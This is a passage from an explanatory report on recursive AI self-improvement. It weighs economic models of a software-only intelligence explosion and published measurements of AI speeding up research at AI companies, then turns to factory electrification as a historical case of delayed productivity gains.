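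Ord therefore describes a plausible course of events in four phases. At first, efficiency grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at the faster pace of AI research. Finally, efficiency levels off as AI approaches the limits of its chips, its training data or the whole approach.

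Rising growth rates do not show that *A* is heading for infinity. Growth could be 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and continue in that pattern forever without *A* ever becoming infinite. Measurements over a limited period also can't establish what will happen afterward, since the outcome depends on the whole course of the curve. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

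He also warns about the choice of what to plot on the vertical axis. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes in half of its attempts. A system that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be worse than people at other things.

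None of this makes a takeoff slow. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. A minimum generation time would limit the number of generations per year, but each generation could still be a large improvement on the last. If so, developers would see fewer intermediate systems before the most powerful ones.

### The loop as a chain of elasticities

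In the equation above, greater efficiency directly increases research labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add a step in between. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find further improvements. Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities.

They ask when this produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stay fixed. The condition is

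*s* + (*a* × *b*) > 1,

where *s* is the elasticity of progress to the existing level of efficiency, *a* is the elasticity of capability to efficiency, and *b* is the elasticity of progress to capability. The first term, *s*, is Jones's 1 − β. In the simpler model the loop *a* × *b* equals λ, which gives the same threshold as before.

Suppose β is 0.4, so *s* is 0.6. If 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability speeds up progress by 1 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.5. Adding *s* gives a total of 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of experiments then halves the effect of capability on progress, the loop's strength falls to 0.25 and the total to 0.85, so progress slows down even though efficiency still has the same effect on capability.

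In the model, progress could slow down even if AI did every part of AI research. This could happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, or if some input ran short, such as human judgement, data, or computing power for training models, running experiments or running the automated researchers. Good, by contrast, thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' own rough numbers, which the next section examines, put the loop below the threshold for now. They also describe slower loops through the wider economy, in which AI revenue pays for more chips.

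Their model allows AI to get better at AI research without getting much better at other work. It separates "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. Optimising an algorithm is a task with a clear score, like much of mathematics and programming, so AI can practise it and check the results. Many other jobs have no such score, and better algorithms may do little for them without data that nobody has collected.

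An acceleration confined to narrow capabilities would not be a capability takeoff, but it could lead to one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover, for instance, an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Reducing that process's computation tenfold cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Reducing it a hundredfold cuts the total to 50.5. Overall efficiency cannot double until AI also improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The same thing happens when a component has little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity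 can become at most twice as fast.

A METR experiment provides some evidence of this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements. If the agents of 2026 run out of easy improvements this quickly, a sudden burst of progress is poor evidence of a lasting acceleration. Later agents may find improvements that these ones could not.

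### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

The most disputed of these shortages is computing power for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with a million automated researchers but no more chips could run hardly any more tests than before. But good researchers can learn more from the same chips by designing tests carefully or running them on a small scale.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require at each level of it, with the amount of hardware fixed:

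- If it is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of computing power, and the condition is the familiar one that λ exceeds β.
- If it is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because only labour's share of the research process counts. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and equal shares for labour and computing power, the relevant comparison is between 0.3 and 0.4, and progress slows down.
- If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually holds research back. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

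These conditions describe where the process ends up, but a lot of progress could come first. With equal weights, as in the earlier example of capital and labour, unlimited labour could at most double the effective amount of research if the elasticity is 0.5, but could multiply it by up to 512 if the elasticity is 0.9. Both values are below 1, but the second would leave room for a very large burst of progress before the bottleneck stopped it.

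Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changes in the price of computing power relative to wages. An elasticity of 2 would mean that companies use 2 percent more computing power per researcher when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Only DeepMind's data cover the whole period.

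They tried this in two ways and got opposite answers.

| | Raw computing power | Experiments near frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | Any computation | Tests on models nearly as large as the company's best |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Meaning | Labour can replace computing power | Labour can't replace experiments |
| Software-only explosion | Possible, if λ exceeds β | Implausible |

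The results differ because the best models grew quickly. The price of a single computation fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought far more computation per researcher. In the first version, they therefore seem to substitute computation for labour easily. But the computation needed to train a leading model rose even faster, so the price of an experiment at that scale went up relative to wages. Companies did not respond by switching from experiments to labour, which suggests that research needs both.

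Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The data for the first version are somewhat better, but its result collapsed after accounting for the size of the company's models, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly.

The second version also has a serious problem. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a reported figure for OpenAI in 2024, one third of the amount used for training, and applied it to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of possible frontier-scale experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, with about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed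 constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that both of their results could be wrong if it changed a lot.

History may also be a poor guide. Their second version lets researchers learn about large models from small ones, but assumes they don't get better at it. If AI became steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from tiny ones, the same hardware would support a growing number of useful tests. The compute bottleneck is a serious reason to doubt a software-only explosion, but these 27 observations can't show whether the bottleneck is real.

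### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

The basic equation also treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a better one.

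His own model, published in October 2026, divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. People do the remaining tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of work on one limits overall progress.

A software-only explosion then requires both to improve quickly enough:

- If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, while a fixed number of people struggle with the remaining ones. Those tasks come to limit the pace of research.
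- If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company can't run any more of it. The same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

For each requirement, Tadepalli estimates a return that must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is close to the ratio λ/β from the basic model. The work AI does per unit of computing power has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

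Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so the return for capability is harder to estimate. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1.

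Both central estimates meet their requirements, but the plausible ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and both requirements held in 49 percent of them. He stresses that the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 percent of the combinations.

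The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. None of the combinations of inputs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate range from about 9 percent to more than 200 percent a year.

The lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If this pattern holds, a company that stopped adding computing power would soon gain little from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because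 their companies kept building larger computers. If so, researchers would look for algorithms that worked well on existing hardware if it stopped growing.

Tadepalli's model omits computing power for experiments, so the 49 percent does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu investigated. Including that bottleneck would make an explosion less likely. The model also assumes that people will always do some tasks, and it makes no special allowance for AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue. Changing these two assumptions would probably make an explosion more likely.

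### Two forecasts with dates

Two earlier models also put dates on the takeoff. Davidson built the first for Open Philanthropy in 2023, and it produced the three-year forecast mentioned earlier. He measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the quality of its software. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

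He then estimated how long it would take to cross that gap. If people did all the research, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, and crossing the gap would take eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment raised this to 12 years. Letting AI help with research on software and chips cut it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

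Alexander reports that few plausible settings of Davidson's model eliminated the acceleration. The model includes bottlenecks, and Davidson's setting for them corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about two thirds, which in Whitfill and Wu's analysis would rule out a lasting explosion from software alone. But spending and hardware also grow in his model, so the limit the bottlenecks impose keeps rising. He left out data as an input, delays in putting AI to use, and sudden conceptual breakthroughs of the kind Yudkowsky expects.

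Davidson's dates now look late. He guessed that investors would recognise AI's importance in about 2034, which Alexander already considered far too late in 2023, and spending has since surged. The median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, but AI already does much of the work at the companies developing it. His estimate of the takeoff's length is harder to judge, because nobody has established whether AI could yet readily automate 20 percent of cognitive work.

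The other forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that an AI better than the best human programmers would arrive in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimated how long people would need to reach it without help from AI or an increase in training compute, and how much AI would speed up the work.

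| Milestone | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5-fold |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25-fold |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250-fold |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | | 2,000-fold |

The table shows the opposing effects of λ and β in another form. Each stage is about five times as hard as the one before, but AI speeds up research by a further factor of five to ten. These effects nearly cancel out, so every stage takes four or five months.

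Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for bottlenecks in their speed-up estimates. They thought the superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. The later rows are much more speculative. Their 80 percent range for the 95-year figure ran from 2.4 years to a million, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

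That month they also replaced the model. The new one, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. They have since moved their forecasts part of the way back. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Another update later in 2026 made their dates only slightly earlier.

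The takeoff forecast is still untested because its starting point, the arrival of a superhuman coder, is predicted for March 2027, three months from now. If the coder arrives later, the estimate of about a year from then to superintelligence could still be right.

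## What has been measured inside AI laboratories

Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much more research a company gets done each time its AI improves. Nobody has measured this directly. Experiments, surveys and company records measure related quantities, and the results range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain.

### Randomised experiments

The best-known experiment found that AI made programmers slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 40 percent.

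The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they still wrongly thought it had sped them up by about 20 percent, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes in an analysis of Anthropic's code output.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers knew their projects very well, had only moderate experience with AI tools, and used models that are nearly two years old. METR couldn't repeat the comparison later because developers were no longer willing to work without AI on half their tasks. Kwa takes this as a sign of real gains, but it is weak evidence, since the developers in 2025 also believed in gains they weren't getting.

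METR has since begun to compare one AI with another instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of examples). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released four months later. Participants with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

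The score is the script's running time, so this design doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own speed. But it covers a single task, and one that suits AI unusually well, because the goal is to reduce a number and each attempt gets quick feedback. Deciding which experiments are worth running has neither of these features.

### Surveys

Survey answers are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, published with Claude Mythos Preview in April, the figure was about four times. Anthropic's staff may well gain more than most, since they know the models better and had early access to a stronger one, but Cunningham and colleagues still think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

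People misjudge their own speed, as the 2025 trial showed, and they use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A twentyfold speedup on such a job overstates the gain, because the job was never worth doing by hand.

The way a company asks the question matters too. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was flawed.

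In the document that reported the survey, Anthropic put AI's effect on the company's pace of progress "well short" of a doubling, and said the effect was in engineering rather than research judgement. This estimate and the survey's fourfold figure could both be true, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast still waits for experiments to finish, and the company has a limited number of chips to run them on.

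### Company records

Anthropic's figures on AI-written code have risen so high that they are no longer very informative. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's approved code, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work went. It could reach 100 percent with no gain in speed if people spent all the time they saved checking Claude's code.

The amount of code per person comes closer to measuring speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates the effect on research, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with the code. In the standard economic model, where output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

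He then varies the assumptions:

- If code substitutes for other work more or less easily (an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2), the answer barely moves, staying between 2.75 and 2.91.
- If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- If AI also writes wordier code, it falls further. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for that brings the gain to about two.

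Kwa estimates that researchers become about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The company's research speeds up by less because it also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the labour gain to the power of 0.55, which gives a company-wide speedup of about 1.7 times. To double the company's pace, each researcher would have to become 3.5 times as productive.

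Kwa's first result varies little with the elasticity, but he points out that this is partly a coincidence, because the elasticity's effect nearly cancels when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. At that multiple the effect no longer cancels, and the same equations give anything from 3.7 to 12 times as much research, depending on the elasticity. Code per engineer also rose more than fivefold in one quarter. It is hard to believe that useful work rose as much, so lines of code probably no longer track research, and may never have done so.

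Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August 2026, including work other than coding. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than its contribution to progress. If all of that 26 percent were work that people used to do, they would have time to do about a third more of the rest. The gain is smaller if much of it is work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

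Anthropic has also tested research judgement, where its staff thought AI helped least. It compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers at points where a project could go several ways. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. The test covers individual decisions within a project, not the choice of a research programme.

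In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company could have used those chips to run experiments, so it evidently considers the agents valuable. But it did not give the starting share, so outsiders cannot calculate the current share, which would be much more informative than the growth. A hundredfold rise could have taken it from 0.01 percent to 1 percent of research computing, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

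### Whether capabilities have sped up

If AI were speeding up AI research substantially, models should be improving faster. The two most widely used measures of model progress are METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI builds the ECI by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

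Growth in both the time horizon and the ECI sped up in 2024 and 2025. The time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, according to ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), but the doubling time shortened to around 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. On the ECI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without the new reasoning methods gained 6.

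Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had really sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two separate straight lines described the data best, one for models that reason step by step before answering and one for the older kind of model. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning puzzles that give a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

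Reasoning models produced a jump and then a steeper straight line, which suggests a new technique more than a feedback loop, because recursive self-improvement should bend the curve upward continuously. Several continuously accelerating curves fitted the data almost as well, so a loop remains possible. The gains are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. Progress elsewhere may be slower.

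Measurement has become harder since then because the models are becoming too capable for the existing tests. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

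The best evidence for a recent acceleration comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

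The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

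Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that released models alone could suggest a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was nearly six points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate, while the smaller Opus 4.7 soon afterwards fell close to the line. Including unreleased models makes the single-jump interpretation much harder to defend.

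Factors other than AI can also increase the pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the increase. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

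Outsiders cannot check how METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached its figure of "about twice", because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, however, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

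Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators. That figure is statistically indistinguishable from 2, the factor at which Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-driven research as a greater danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

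### How strong the loop is

A doubled pace does not establish that the acceleration can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the condition from their model. In the form they use for this, it reads

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

The model assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research, the ratio of their growth rates, is 1. The 6.5 comes from Epoch's data on how scores rise with training computation, in which a tenfold increase in computation adds about 15 points. The model assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect.

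These figures imply a threshold of about 15 percent more research effort per point. If a model one point better raises research effort by 15 percent, then at a return of 1, efficiency also rises by 15 percent, and multiplying 0.15 by 6.5 gives about one more point. Each one-point gain therefore produces another. If research effort rises by less than 15 percent per point, the gains shrink with each round.

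To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was no good evidence that AI sped up engineers. If research is now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Even with that survey figure, which is probably too high, the loop has only a little over half the strength it needs.

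The result is sensitive to its inputs. The figure of efficiency tripling every year comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI covers the whole training process and puts the gain at tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list this estimate but do not run the calibration with it. The table below shows the calibration with Ho's estimate, and also the result if AI has only doubled research productivity. A loop strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

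| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | Gain needed per point | Loop strength, 4-fold productivity gain | Loop strength, 2-fold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |

A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 percent a point, well short of either threshold. But with tenfold efficiency growth and a fourfold productivity gain, the loop is already strong enough. The bottom row matters because research effort may now be more than tripling. If companies are putting far more computing power into coding agents, as OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests, faster progress partly reflects more effort, and the return on that effort falls back.

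METR's November pilot provides a check on the survey that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Fable 5 scores 7.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI, so a 1.8-fold speed-up works out to about 8 percent per point, compounded, which is close to the survey's figure. The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, because Epoch's scores for both models are uncertain by a few points and the gain on one well-suited task is likely to exceed the gain across all of research.

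The gain per ECI point can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the gain should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by how many extra copies of a model one point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues derive 15 to 30 percent more copies per point from a 2023 study. At those values, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 percent threshold. The 2023 study is too old to rely on heavily, and no company publishes its share, but companies could disclose it and outsiders could track it.

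A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total comes to twice the original gain. So METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is compatible with a loop at half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress would settle at the higher speed as long as staff and hardware kept growing.

The futurist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much weaker. In September he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, but with sharply diminishing returns, so that keeping up the pace takes ever more resources. He cites Cunningham and colleagues' model in his chart of the loop's strength, but by their numbers the loop would need to be only a little under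 twice as strong to sustain itself.

Most of that gap can come from how one defines the gain from AI. With the threshold at 15 percent a point, Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that 16 points of progress made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The typical answer in Anthropic's staff survey was far higher. But Kwa's 2.5-fold gain per researcher shrinks to about 1.7 for the company as a whole. That is 3 percent a point, which leaves the loop about five times too weak. The company-wide figure is the right one to use in the formula, because research effort includes computing power as well as labour. On this point, Naam's range is easier to defend than the 9 percent, which Cunningham and colleagues offer as an upper bound.

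His claim that there were no signs of acceleration was weaker, and METR's assessment appeared less than six weeks later. A loop with a fifth of the necessary strength should raise the pace by about a quarter, not by the 70 percent that METR attributes to AI in its central estimate. That estimate may be too high, and METR's figure of 1.4 across all developers would narrow the difference. Alternatively, recent points may be worth more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average taken since February 2025 would then understate the loop's current strength.

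## Factory electrification as a case study of delay

The experiments and company records above measure how fast AI itself improves. The case for slow effects rests mainly on history, especially the electrification of American factories. Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David made the slow electrification of factories famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He compared it with the spread of computers, which at the time seemed to be doing little for productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. Around 1900, according to the newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric motors still drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light.

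### Four ways to drive a machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' reports from the period to reconstruct how factories delivered power to their machines.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. Belts connected it to iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. More belts led down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts even if the work called for a different order. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, production stopped in the whole room or factory. Turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

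The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. Electricity gave a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed as it was, with one of the mill's motors driving 1,200 looms. A shoe factory in Maine was still using this system of motor and shafts in the early 1960s.

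In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each group of related machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept working, or run it alone at night. The short shafts could also point in any direction, so buildings could take new shapes. Factories typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal, but fuel made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 percent of those costs.

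Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. This changed the factory in several ways:

- **Flow of materials.** Machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them. Under group drive, the machines within a group still had to line up along a shaft.
- **Buildings.** Long shafts waste power, which favoured compact factories with several floors. Wires lose very little, so a factory could spread out on one level. Its roof and walls could also be lighter, because they no longer supported heavy shafts.
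- **Headroom.** With no belts in the way, overhead cranes could carry heavy pieces to any machine, and skylights could let in daylight.
- **Stoppages.** A breakdown stopped one machine. Managers could also move or add a machine without disturbing the others.

With unit drive, each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so the motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of a single group motor. Its main benefit was higher output. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. However, these were enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, and companies with disappointing results had less reason to report them.

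### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came. The last two columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of drive capacity | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

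Steam engines still provided about 80 percent of factory power capacity in 1900. Over the next two decades electric motors overtook them, yet output per unit of capital kept falling. Between 1919 and 1929 it rose by half, as factories increased their output by 64 percent with only 8 percent more capital and 5 percent fewer hours of work.

Total factor productivity, which had grown slowly for three decades, followed the same pattern. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give its growth rate as 0.2 percent a year for 1909–1919, 5.3 percent for 1919–1929 and slightly under 2 percent for 1929–1937. A bad year in 1919 could have exaggerated the jump, but trend growth in output per hour also rose, from 1.5 percent a year before the First World War to 5.1 percent in the 1920s.

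The surge was also broad. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which spreads evenly through the economy, and "mushroom" growth, which appears in scattered places. Growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, which suggests a common cause. Electrification is a good candidate because output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

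Electrification was probably not the only cause of the decade's growth in manufacturing TFP. Estimates by David and later economic historians attribute between a quarter and a half of that growth to electrification, according to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025). Factories were also adopting Henry Ford's assembly line, machines for moving materials, and continuous chemical processes. These often worked better with electricity, so any division of the credit is somewhat arbitrary.

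### Why it took forty years

Old factories still worked, so an owner deciding whether to rebuild had to weigh the full cost of a new plant against only the running costs of the old one, which was already paid for. David and Wright think this largely explains the slow adoption before the 1920s. Many owners added motors to their existing equipment, which saved some energy but left the layout unchanged. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies built new factories and could design them around unit drive.

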